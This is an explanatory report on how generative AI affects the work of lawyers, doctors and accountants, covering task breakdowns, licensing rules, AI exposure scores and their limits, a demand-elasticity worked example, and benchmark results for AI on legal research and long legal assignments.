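# Generative AI in law, medicine and other licensed professions: the evidence on tasks, jobs and working practice

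## Professional tasks, jobs and licences

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content by recombining patterns from its training material. Much of its output, such as memos, summaries, letters and draft contracts, resembles what clients and patients pay lawyers, doctors and accountants to write. Law, medicine and accounting are licensed professions, meaning that public authorities control who may do some or all of the work. Generative AI can now do many of the tasks in a professional's week, yet employment in these professions has so far changed much less than one would expect from measures of technical capability. This is partly because of how the work divides into tasks and who may legally do each one.

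### A week's work, task by task

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a research memo, a prescription or a reconciled bank account. A job is the set of tasks that an employer or client pays one person to do. Researchers who study technology and work usually start from tasks, because a machine rarely takes over all of a job's tasks at once. The US government's O*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation. Its page *How do they match* breaks accounting into tasks such as computing taxes owed, maintaining budgets and reporting audit results to management.

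The table below sorts typical duties into six kinds of task. Most come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profiles *Lawyers*, *Physicians and Surgeons* and *Accountants and Auditors*.

| Kind of task | Lawyer | Doctor | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Finding the laws and rulings that bear on a case | Taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests | Inspecting account books and systems |
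| Drafting | Contracts, wills, court papers | Visit notes, referral letters | Tax returns, audit reports |
| Record keeping | Case files | Patient charts | Ledgers and invoices |
| Advising | Explaining rights and options | Counselling on treatment, diet and prevention | Explaining findings to managers and clients |
| Deciding | Choosing a legal strategy | Settling on a diagnosis and a plan | Judging whether accounts are materially wrong |
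| Signing | Court filings | Prescriptions and orders | Company reports to the securities regulator |

It is harder to find out how long each kind of task takes. For lawyers, the best detail comes from the invoices analysed in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (Remus and Levy, 2017), which law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015. Each entry carried one of 114 standard task codes, which the paper groups into thirteen categories. For a firm of more than a thousand lawyers, its percentages work out to about eleven and a half hours of legal analysis and strategy in every forty billed, five and a half of court appearances and preparation, four and a half of legal writing, and a little under four each of advising clients and investigating facts.

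The invoices put legal research at twelve minutes, which is implausibly low. One interviewee told Remus and Levy that clients dislike paying for research, so the partner who prepares the bill may list those hours under another heading. The invoices also leave out lawyers on short contracts and solo practitioners, who are about 40% of practising American lawyers. Public defenders spend their time quite differently from the lawyers in the invoices. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) points out that research and writing are only part of a public defender's work, and argues for dividing the job into narrow tasks because the risks of using AI vary so much between them.

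In a 2024 American Medical Association survey with nearly 18,000 responses, doctors reported working an average of 57.8 hours a week (Berg, 2025, *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home*). They spent 27.2 hours on direct patient care, 13 on indirect care (entering orders, writing notes, interpreting test results and making referrals) and 7.3 on administration such as insurance forms and meetings. The article does not account for the remaining ten hours. More than a fifth of the doctors spent over eight hours a week on the electronic health record outside normal working time. The average for fully trained doctors was similar in 2025, at 58.4 hours (Garvey, *General surgery residents work an average of 75 hours a week*).

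An accountant's week depends on the calendar, with peaks at quarterly audits and in tax season. For junior staff much of the work belongs to the month-end close, when a company settles its books for the month. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, who built a test of AI around the close, divide it into four types of task:

- Reconciliation means tying two sources together, say a bank statement and a ledger, and explaining any differences.
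- Data entry means posting transactions, bills and invoices.
- Variance analysis means comparing actual figures with a budget or an earlier period and finding out why they differ.
- Schedules and accruals are the supporting calculations, including costs that belong to the month although the bill has not arrived.

Sociologists see a common pattern beneath these differences. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) takes this pattern from Andrew Abbott's 1988 study of the professions, which described professional work as diagnosis, inference and treatment. The professional classifies the client's problem, reasons about what to do, and acts. The terms are medical, but a tax accountant goes through the same steps when classifying an odd payment, working out which rule governs it and filing the return. In Abbott's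 account, members of a profession keep control of their area of work by claiming the expertise those steps need, which is why software that appears to interpret and advise unsettles them more than a tool that only speeds up typing.

### Exposure, automation and displacement

Task exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially at equal quality. If AI could do this for ten of an occupation's twenty tasks, the occupation's exposure is 50%. Researchers use different rules for scoring tasks. Exposure measures technical potential and does not by itself show what will happen to jobs. A related measure, observed exposure, also takes into account how much people actually use AI for those tasks.

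Automation means that AI does a task itself, though a person may still check the result. Augmentation means that a person does the task and AI makes the work faster or better. The business scholar Ethan Mollick, whom Faulconbridge and colleagues cite, divides tasks slightly differently, into those people keep for themselves, those they delegate to AI and check carefully, and those they hand over without checking. Checking matters a good deal in licensed work because it takes professionals' time even when the software does everything else.

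Displacement is a fall in employment or hiring that the technology causes. Automation doesn't always lead to it, because workers can spend the freed hours on other tasks, or a lower price can bring in more customers. The share of the working week that AI speeds up also limits displacement. If that share is *s* and AI speeds it up by a factor *k*, the same work takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of the old time. If software halved the 13 hours that doctors spend on indirect care, their week would shorten by 6.5 hours, or 11%. If it removed everything except direct care, a doctor could see only about twice as many patients in the same hours, unless the visits themselves became shorter. Direct care is a bottleneck task in this example, one that AI cannot take over and that therefore limits how much the whole job speeds up.

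Document review is an example of how a job can lose a task and still continue. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, which someone has to pick out from the files. Predictive coding, a machine-learning method, automates much of this work. Lawyers label a sample of documents, and the software uses the labels to sort the rest. In March 2011 the *New York Times* reported on it under the headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Document review made up only 4.1% of the largest firms' billed hours in the invoices that Remus and Levy studied. According to the ABA Journal's *Experts say AI isn't replacing lawyers*, those firms had by then largely automated the task or sent it elsewhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 859,000 lawyers' jobs in 2023 and projected 5% growth over the following decade.

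Remus and Levy note that firms had already passed much of their document review to cheaper contract lawyers by the time of the 2008 financial crisis, so software does not explain the whole shift. Contract lawyers do not appear in the invoices, so any work they lost to software doesn't appear there either. The job of the law-firm lawyer survived, but that does not show that every job that once included document review did.

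### What a licence does

A professional licence reserves certain acts for people whom a public authority has approved, and it makes those people answerable for their errors.

In the United States, approval to practise comes mostly from the individual states. Lawyers usually have to earn a law degree and pass the bar examination, and an admitting board checks their character, so a felony conviction or academic misconduct can keep an applicant out. Doctors must graduate from an accredited medical school, complete residency training (usually three to seven years of supervised hospital work) and pass a national examination. The rules for accounting are looser, and a company may hire anyone to keep its books. But an accountant who files a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, must be a Certified Public Accountant, which requires passing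 a national examination and normally 150 semester hours of college study. The reserved acts do not cover what people do for themselves, so a person with no legal training may still argue their own case in court.

When licensed professionals sign off on work, they approve it and take legal responsibility for it. If the work is bad, the client or patient can sue, and the licensing body can discipline the professional or take away their licence. Software has no licence, so where the law requires sign-off, a licensed person must still give it, however little of the work they did. Because they are responsible for the work, they have good reason to read it carefully before signing.

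The usual justification for licensing is that clients cannot easily judge professional work, at least until a mistake has lost them a lawsuit or harmed their health. Critics reply that it mainly protects licence holders' incomes and prices poorer people out. Remus and Levy concede that the legal profession sometimes acts in its own interest and argue that existing rules needlessly impede new technology, but they still defend professional norms and regulation. Much of the dispute is about whether another safeguard, such as testing the software itself, could protect clients as well as a personal licence does.

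### The tools

Most of the tools are built around a large language model, a program that generates text after training on a very large amount of it. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the user types a question in ordinary language and the model writes a reply. The main hazard for professional use is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement or invented source as fact, such as a made-up court decision that can look exactly like a real one.

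Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. They take longer and cost more per question, and developers intend them for problems where a quick reply tends to be wrong, such as multi-step calculations.

Retrieval-augmented generation makes a model less dependent on what it learned in training. The system first fetches documents, such as statutes or medical guidelines, and the model bases its answer on them. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes legal platforms of this type, which combine research with drafting so a user can produce a document from retrieved authorities. Readers can check such an answer against its sources, though the model may still misstate them.

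An agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to other software. It chooses an action, such as opening a spreadsheet or posting a journal entry, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it finishes or reaches a limit. The agents that Benchek and colleagues tested could use 91 tools, including email, file handling and accounting software, and had up to 500 steps per task.

In medicine, an ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a list of possible diagnoses. It is much older than generative AI. Many systems apply fixed rules, but newer ones use language models.

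None of these is much use to a firm without complementary software that gives the model access to records, document search, checking tools, and logs of who or what changed a file. The model can also be built into that software. MIT Sloan describes a bookkeeping product in which AI classifies transactions, summarises contracts and flags anomalies inside the accounting system.

### The kinds of evidence

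Researchers have approached the effect of these tools on professional work from several directions, and each design answers a different question.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Which tasks AI could speed up in principle | Whether anyone uses it for them, or whether jobs disappear |
| Tests of AI working alone | How often a model's output meets fixed requirements | How the model fares with real clients and incomplete files |
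| Randomised experiments | Whether access to AI changes the speed or quality of set work | Whether the effect lasts in daily practice |
| Trials with real patients | Whether AI changes care in a working clinic | Whether other clinics, or newer models, would see the same |
| Records and surveys of use | Who uses AI, how often and for what | Whether the work gets better as a result |
| Market and employment data | Whether hiring, fees or caseloads moved | On their own, whether AI was the cause |
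| Regulatory pilots | What happens when a regulator relaxes a rule for a few providers | What would happen if the rule changed for everyone |

When AI is tested working alone, the results can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Graders often split a task into separate requirements, an average of 13.7 per task in the accounting test by Benchek and colleagues. Researchers can then report either the share of single requirements met or the all-pass score, the share of tasks on which the AI meets every requirement. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of fourteen requirements would get the whole task right slightly less than half the time. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same tasks, which narrows the gap between the two scores, but the gap is usually still wide. A professional who has to sign the work cares mostly about the all-pass score.

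A doctor who uses an AI tool with one patient may treat the next one differently too, so assigning patients individually can make the tool's effect harder to measure. Researchers therefore often run cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign groups, such as all the patients of one clinician, to treatment or control.

In market and employment data, nobody has been assigned to use AI or go without it, so researchers have to find a comparison group afterwards. The most common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses it to study people who go to court without a lawyer. The paper takes the change in the share of self-represented cases among ordinary civil lawsuits in 89 federal court districts and subtracts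 the change among petitions from prisoners, who presumably have far less access to chatbots. This removes the effect of anything that raised both shares equally, such as a shift in court procedure. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI, which no data can fully confirm. Researchers usually test this assumption by checking whether the trends already differed in earlier years, and adjust the estimate if they did.

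## Exposure scores and what they predict about jobs

Exposure scores came before most of the other evidence because researchers can calculate them before anyone adopts AI, using only a list of tasks and a rule for deciding which ones the technology could speed up. The most widely used rule comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

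### Scoring a task

Eloundou and colleagues took 19,265 tasks from the O*NET database. Raters judged whether a language model would let a worker of average skill finish a task in half the time or less, at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice, or not care, that a model had helped. The raters chose among three labels:

- E0 means no exposure. The model saves less than half the time or makes the result worse. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction also belong here.
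- E1 means direct exposure. The model alone, in an ordinary chat window, cuts the time by at least half.
- E2 means exposure through software. The model alone is not enough, but someone could build a program around it that would cut the time by at least half.

Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold of half somewhat arbitrary, and they expected real savings to fall short of their estimates.

The raters had to imagine a model that could read about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year. These limits put much professional work under E2. Their instructions include the example of software that gathers all the earlier cases in an area of law and writes a research memo. They also include an allergist's prescribing, where the model can suggest diagnoses and write out the prescription but a person still has to make the final decision. Models can now read far longer documents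 and search the web, so some tasks that were E2 in 2023 would be E1 today.

An occupation's score depends on how many of its tasks carry each label. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of tasks with those labels, the three summary scores are:

- α = E1, a lower bound that covers the model alone
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, a middle score that gives half credit for tasks needing extra software
- ζ = E1 + E2, an upper bound that assumes someone has built all of that software

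Suppose an occupation has twenty tasks, of which four are E1, ten are E2 and six are E0. Its α is 20%, its β is 45% and its ζ is 70%. A single "exposure" figure for a job uses one of these measures, and the choice can more than triple the figure.

Across all tasks, α was about 15%, while ζ was 47% when people rated the tasks and 56% when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rated them. The gap between α and ζ is wider for whole jobs. In the version of *GPTs are GPTs* that *Science* published in 2024, the model alone could affect more than half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, and adding complementary software raised that share to just over 46%. So most of the measured potential depends on systems that a firm has to buy or build, connect to its records and learn to trust before anyone saves time.

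### The choice of rater

The human raters were the authors themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well, but Eloundou and colleagues concede that they came from a narrow range of occupations and could misjudge unfamiliar work. On α, people and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.22. These figures can both be true because most tasks have no direct exposure, so two raters can agree on nearly all of those and still pick different tasks as exposed.

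Human raters and GPT-4 also tended to have trouble rating tasks where a rule or custom calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy, such as making decisions and counselling. Much of the work reserved for licence holders is of this kind, so the ratings are probably least reliable for the tasks that matter most to this report.

Newer models have not settled the matter. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three frontier models. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between raters, and agreement fell as low as 57%. One of the authors gives a more concrete version in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*: across GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ran from 14% to 51%. Accountants are among the disputed cases. Claude 4.5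 rated them highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 put them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*

The choice of model can affect the results of any later study that uses the exposure scores. When Yin and colleagues ran the same difference-in-differences analysis with different models' ratings, one county-level estimate went from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one. One safeguard is to try several scores. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), did this with five exposure measures and labour-market data.

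Exposure scores can also come from asking people who do the work. The UN's International Labour Organization collected judgements from 1,640 workers on 2,861 tasks, had experts review them, and trained a model on the result to score the remaining tasks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses those scores to compare countries.

The basic formulas count every task equally, although a lawyer may spend hours on one and minutes on another. In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues weighted each task by its estimated share of the working day, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at between 0.93 and 0.98. This suggests that equal weighting has little effect on the overall ranking of occupations, though it could still produce a large error for one profession.

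### Abilities instead of tasks

*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) bases its exposure scores on human abilities, such as written comprehension, inductive reasoning or a steady hand. O*NET describes each occupation by how much it draws on 52 of these abilities. The paper links the abilities to ten uses of AI, including image recognition, translation, strategy games and language modelling. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026), which compares seven exposure measures, the links come from a survey of 2,000 crowd workers, 200 for each use.

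The calculation has two steps. The exposure of ability *j* is the sum of its ten relatedness ratings, *A*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ. The exposure of occupation *k* is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

AIOE*ₖ* = Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ × *L*ⱼₖ × *I*ⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (*L*ⱼₖ × *I*ⱼₖ)

Here *L* is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and *I* is how important it is. The resulting score has no natural unit, so it can rank lawyers above nurses in exposure but cannot show what share of either group's work AI could speed up.

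After ChatGPT appeared, Felten and colleagues recalculated the index to count only language modelling, one of the ten AI uses it originally covered. The two versions correlate at 0.979, but the top of the list changed a good deal. Accountants and auditors fell from 8th to outside the new top 20, which university teachers dominate. Judges moved from 6th to 17th. Among industries, legal services rose from fourth place to first, while accounting and tax services dropped from second place to outside the top five. Physicians are in neither top 20.

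### Observed exposure

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the measure called observed exposure. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* sets out how they calculated it:

1. Keep only the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues labelled E1 or E2.
2. Drop those that rarely turn up in work-related use of Claude. Steele and Cruz put the cut-off at about 100 queries.
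3. Give each remaining task a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × the share of its use that is automated. A task that people only ever do with Claude's help scores 0.5, and one they always hand over scores 1.
4. Average the scores across the occupation, weighting each task by the time it takes.

Anthropic counts use as automation when the user delegates the task and makes at most small corrections, and as augmentation when the user asks for an explanation, a critique or help refining a draft.

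Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure. In computing and mathematical jobs, the β scores cover 94% of tasks, but actual Claude use covers 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed coverage, at 75%, while 30% of workers are in occupations with no measurable coverage. The rubric does well in one respect, since tasks rated E0, which the raters thought impossible for the model, account for only 3% of Claude use. But people also hardly use Claude for many tasks rated feasible. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do this. Anthropic suggests that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks may explain such gaps.

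Other data also show that exposure only partly predicts use. Murugan and colleagues found that a country whose exposure score is 0.1 higher has roughly twelve times the Claude use per working-age person. But the share of white-collar jobs alone explains 91% of the variation in national exposure, so at that level the score is close to a measure of office work. Within the United States, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked a nationally representative survey to detailed tasks and found that exposure scores only partly explain where workers use AI.

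A measure built on one company's product also reflects who uses that product. Steele and Cruz found that people used ChatGPT more for making decisions and interpreting information, and Claude more for teaching and advising. Use of a hospital's documentation system or a law firm's research platform may not appear in either company's records, so observed exposure could understate use in the professions that buy specialised tools.

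Anthropic then used a difference-in-differences design to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. The gap between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and the change is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group, from 3% to 6%, but not the loss of a few thousand jobs in one profession.

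Unemployment figures by occupation also leave out people who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation on record. Anthropic found that the rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations had fallen 14% compared with 2022. That result is barely statistically significant, and some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to university.

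### Adding licences and demand

In *The AI jobs transition framework*, published by OpenAI in April 2026, Richmond (2026) argues that exposure alone is too blunt a measure. Richmond also considers whether the work still needs a person and whether customers would buy much more of it if it became cheaper. The framework uses the answers to sort 921 American occupations into four groups.

| Group | Exposure | Need for a person | Response of demand to lower prices | Share of jobs |
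|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | High | Weak | Too small or unclear | 18% |
| Will reorganise | High | Strong | Too small to absorb the time saved | 24% |
| Grow with AI | High | Varies | Large enough to support more work | 12% |
| Less immediate change | Often low | Varies | No clear direction | 46% |

A job can need a person for physical reasons, because it depends on trust and relationships, or because regulation requires one. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most American jurisdictions a human must certify each transcript. Regulation also requires lawyers and judges to be people. Richmond lists accountants, teachers and nurses as exposed occupations that are likely to remain led by people.

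A profession can shrink even if it keeps all its legal protections. Richmond gives the example of a lawyer whom the law still requires for accountability and representation but who can now handle much more work. If lower prices do not bring in many more clients, the profession may need fewer lawyers.

The weak point is that AI models produced the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the judgements about human necessity, and OpenAI's models also estimated the demand elasticities (how much more people buy when the price falls). Richmond calls the elasticities rough indicators and presents them as largely consistent with published research. But the estimates for teachers range from −0.3 to −0.45, compared with −0.72 in the study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites. Given how much models disagreed when Yin and colleagues had them rate something simpler, the boundaries between the groups deserve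 little confidence.

So far, the framework's groups have not predicted which jobs do better or worse in the labour market. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three highly exposed groups and by 0.6 points among jobs predicted to change least.

### Lawyers, doctors and accountants compared

| Source | Lawyers | Doctors | Accountants |
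|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | β of 43% for jobs needing the most preparation, a group that includes lawyers | β of 36% for jobs that require an internship or residency | ζ of 100% by GPT-4's rating |
| Felten and colleagues | Legal services are the most exposed industry in the language-model version | Outside the top 20 occupations | 8th in the original index, outside the top 20 in the language-model version |
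| Anthropic | Representing clients in court is beyond AI's reach | Drug refills are feasible, with no use observed | Financial analysts, a neighbouring occupation, are among the most exposed |
| Richmond | Regulation requires a person | Health work tends to have low demand elasticity | Exposed but led by people |
| Steele and Cruz, average of five measures | Law is above the median | Near the median | Finance is above the median |

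Exposure scores fairly consistently rank desk-based law and accounting above medicine. Doctors score lower on both task-based and ability-based measures because they physically examine and treat patients, but they also write a great deal, which raises their scores towards the middle.

Accountants' position varies the most between measures. Their 100% score comes from GPT-4, which rated every task on their O*NET list as one where suitable software could halve the time needed. GPT-4 gave 85 other occupations the same score, whereas human raters gave it to only 15, including tax preparers. A 100% score does not mean that software can do an accountant's job, and Eloundou and colleagues warn that task lists may omit skills that competent work tacitly requires. Accountants rank lower in Felten and colleagues' index when it counts only language modelling, presumably because their work relies more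 on skill with numbers than with prose.

Steele and Cruz describe a 2018 rubric for machine learning that rated high-stakes tasks as less suitable for machines. Newer rubrics have no such rule, and this alone would raise the scores of people who prescribe drugs or sign audit reports. The stakes of a task can be left out of a score that measures technical potential, but they need to be included in a forecast of what firms will delegate.

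### From exposure to employment

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* points out that researchers who use these scores are careful not to equate them with job losses. Part of the reason is that averaging task scores treats a saving on any task as equal to a saving on any other. Murugan and colleagues collect several objections to this assumption.

AI can save very different amounts of time in two jobs with the same exposure score, depending on the order of the work. For example, two jobs might each have ten steps, five of which AI can do. If the five come in a row, a person can hand them all over and check the result once. If they alternate with steps that need a person, that person has to hand over, check and take back each one separately.

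The other objection is that employment may not fall until AI has reached every task in a job to some degree. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply an "O-ring" model to automation, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a job that fits this model, one badly done task spoils the value of the rest, so time freed by AI is worth spending on the bottleneck tasks the worker still does by hand. A litigator whose research takes half as long may prepare more thoroughly for the hearing, and the client may be happy to pay for it. Anthropic also cites research in which high average exposure reduced demand for an occupation, but concentration of exposure in a few tasks counteracted this effect.

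Steele and Cruz illustrate the general point with a firm that produces ten reports from equal amounts of software and analysts' time. When the software becomes twice as efficient, output rises to about 13.3 reports if software cannot easily replace analysts' work, and to 14.8 if it can. The harder it is to replace analysts with software, the more their time limits output, and the less sense it makes to do without them.

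In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation's effect on jobs and pay depends on the expertise needed for the remaining tasks. When automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more skill, so fewer people can do it and pay tends to rise. When it removes the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment tends to grow and pay to fall. Steele and Cruz cite a study of job postings in 39 countries that fits the first case. It found that wages rose slightly over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

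If AI enters the data and matches bank statements, accountants are left with judgement and explanation, which would mean fewer and better-paid accountants. A legal tool good enough to choose the strategy would instead mean more people doing legal work at lower pay, because people with less training could handle clients. But licensing can keep those people out. If only qualified lawyers are allowed to give the advice, they may keep the gain, because their costs fall while their fees stay the same.

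### A worked example

Finally, the effect of exposure on jobs depends on demand. Suppose AI halves the time a lawyer spends on tasks that take up 40% of their hours. Each matter (a case or deal) then needs 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.8 of the labour it needed before. Suppose also that fees fall in proportion, to 0.8 of their old level.

The number of extra matters clients bring depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in demand for each 1% fall in price. If *e* is constant, the number of matters is multiplied by 0.8^(−*e*). Total labour is the labour per matter times the number of matters, so it is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.8^(−*e*) = 0.8^(1−*e*).

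| Elasticity (*e*) | Matters, if there were 100 before | Change in total labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −20% |
| 0.5 | 112 | −11% |
| 1 | 125 | No change |
| 1.5 | 140 | +12% |

The same exposure and the same time saved can therefore shrink the profession or enlarge it. The turning point is a price elasticity of demand of one, where clients' total spending stays the same as prices fall. When cheaper production leads to greater use of the input, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for fuel in 1865.

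The assumption most likely to fail is that fees fall as fast as costs, because firms may keep part of the saving. If fees drop by only 10% while each matter still needs 20% less labour, an elasticity of 1.5 brings in 17% more matters, and total labour falls by 6% instead of rising by 12%. The elasticity would have to be above 2.1 to keep total labour from falling. If fees do not fall at all, demand should not grow, and labour falls by the full 20%.

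Checking the AI's work may also reduce the time saved. If it takes up a quarter of the saving, each matter needs 0.85 of the old labour rather than 0.8. The loss at *e* = 0.5 and the gain at *e* = 1.5 then both shrink to about 8%.

Some clients hardly respond to price. A company that is legally required to have its accounts audited will not buy a second audit because the price falls, so its elasticity is near zero. Insured patients pay only part of the cost of a visit, and may be limited instead by the wait for an appointment. Richmond's instructions to the model pushed elasticities towards zero where emergencies, legal mandates, insurance reimbursement or licensing fix the amount of work. But a lower fee could matter a great deal to people who went without a lawyer because of the cost. A single *e* for a whole profession averages over all these clients.

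*e* is also unlikely to stay constant as prices keep falling. If AI cut the labour per matter to a tenth, the formula with *e* = 1.5 would predict more than three times as many lawyers, which is hard to believe because at some point clients have all the contracts and wills they want. Richmond also notes that automation could make output so abundant that demand no longer keeps up.

The formula also assumes that lawyers do all the extra work, with pay and hours per lawyer unchanged. If clients use AI to handle simple matters themselves, or firms give the new work to paralegals, lawyers' employment can fall while legal activity grows. Where demand does rise enough to require 12% more professionals, licensing slows the growth in their numbers. Training a doctor takes years after medical school, so higher demand would first lead to longer waits, longer hours or higher fees, and the higher fees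 would offset some of the price cut that created the demand.

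## Tests of AI working alone on legal and medical tasks

Exposure scores rest on raters' guesses about what a model could do with a task. Researchers can check some of those guesses with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed standard for marking the answers. The best models now do well on short legal questions, and they often outscore doctors on written medical cases. On longer legal assignments, the models meet nearly all the individual requirements but get only about a quarter of the assignments entirely right.

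### Legal questions

LegalBench is a large collection of short legal reasoning tasks. The Stanford research group Hazy Research sorts them into six types, including spotting the legal questions a set of facts raises, recalling a rule, and working out how a case should end under a given rule. One question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The best answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. Models that answer Rule 5, which covers later filings, are marked wrong.

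Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, regularly ranks them by their scores on *LegalBench*. In its table of 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56% and Gemini 4 Argon third with 88.30%. Older models scored lower, with GPT-4 Turbo at 80.46% and GPT-3.5 at 64.37%. The top 42 models were within five points of one another, so the test no longer separates them well. The questions are also public, and developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not.

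Legal research questions are harder because the model has to find the law as well as apply it. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at Vals AI had 15 practising attorneys write and review 413 such questions. Each question took about four hours of attorney time and comes with a model answer, a list of sources and a marking scheme averaging 9.4 yes-or-no criteria.

In one sample question, a Virginia haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt before repairing them, and the haulage company stops paying the lease. The task is to decide whether it may stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers. The answer depends on special rules for leases in which the lessor only provides the money.

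The model works as an agent with web search and a database of court decisions, and has up to three hours to answer. Another model, GPT-5.4, grades the answer, which counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and every source it cites is valid. Drozdov and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's grading against that of three attorneys on 341 criteria. GPT-5.4 matched the attorneys' majority view 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for individual attorneys.

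Claude Opus 4.8 did best of thirteen models released between February and June 2026, scoring 42.9% all-pass and 85.4% with partial credit across all 413 questions. By 17 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 55.29% all-pass and 90.58% with partial credit in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* ranking. That ranking uses only the 208 private test questions, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

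The failures were often serious. Drozdov and colleagues found that in about 41% of them, the model missed a criterion in the highest-weighted group, which covers the central legal conclusion. Models did worse on questions where legal authorities conflict, for example because courts disagree. On average, they got 20.4% of those questions fully right, compared with 29.9% of the rest. They also did much worse on family law (14.9%) than on health law (44.2%).

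Searching more did not help. Opus 4.8 took the fewest steps of any model and scored 42.9%, while Kimi K2.6 took nearly a hundred per question and scored 15.5%. But without tools, Opus 4.8 scored 8.7%, so most of its success came from finding and reading the law, which is a strong argument for complementary software.

### Whole legal assignments

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has built a test that is closer to a junior lawyer's daily work. The test, released in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice. Each task begins with a folder of documents on the matter and an instruction of about fifty words, written as a partner would write to an associate.

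In one task, a fictional software company is about to be sold for $458 million. Some of its contracts have change-of-control clauses, which let the other party cancel or renegotiate if the company gets a new owner. The agent must identify the relevant deal documents, find the clauses, judge the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The documents include eight important contracts and material that may be irrelevant, such as the annual report and a deferred compensation plan.

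The marking scheme for this task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that its designers planted in the documents. Each issue has four to nine criteria, which cover points such as the underlying facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. Language models mark the work, which must meet every criterion for the task to count as complete. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a report covering eight of ten risks is materially incomplete, because a missing risk could change the terms of the deal or come to light after closing.

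*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported the first scores, which were very low. In July the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own version, described in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), and 13 of the 28 models did not fully pass a single task. By October the leading model in a Vals AI run was passing about a quarter of tasks, according to Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that also produces legal benchmarks. The November scores come from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. The latter gives no credit for work containing a serious false statement.

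| Date in 2026 | Tester | Leading model | Single criteria met | All-pass score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Grupen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Not reported | 7.1% |
| 7 July | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% |
| 19 November | Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
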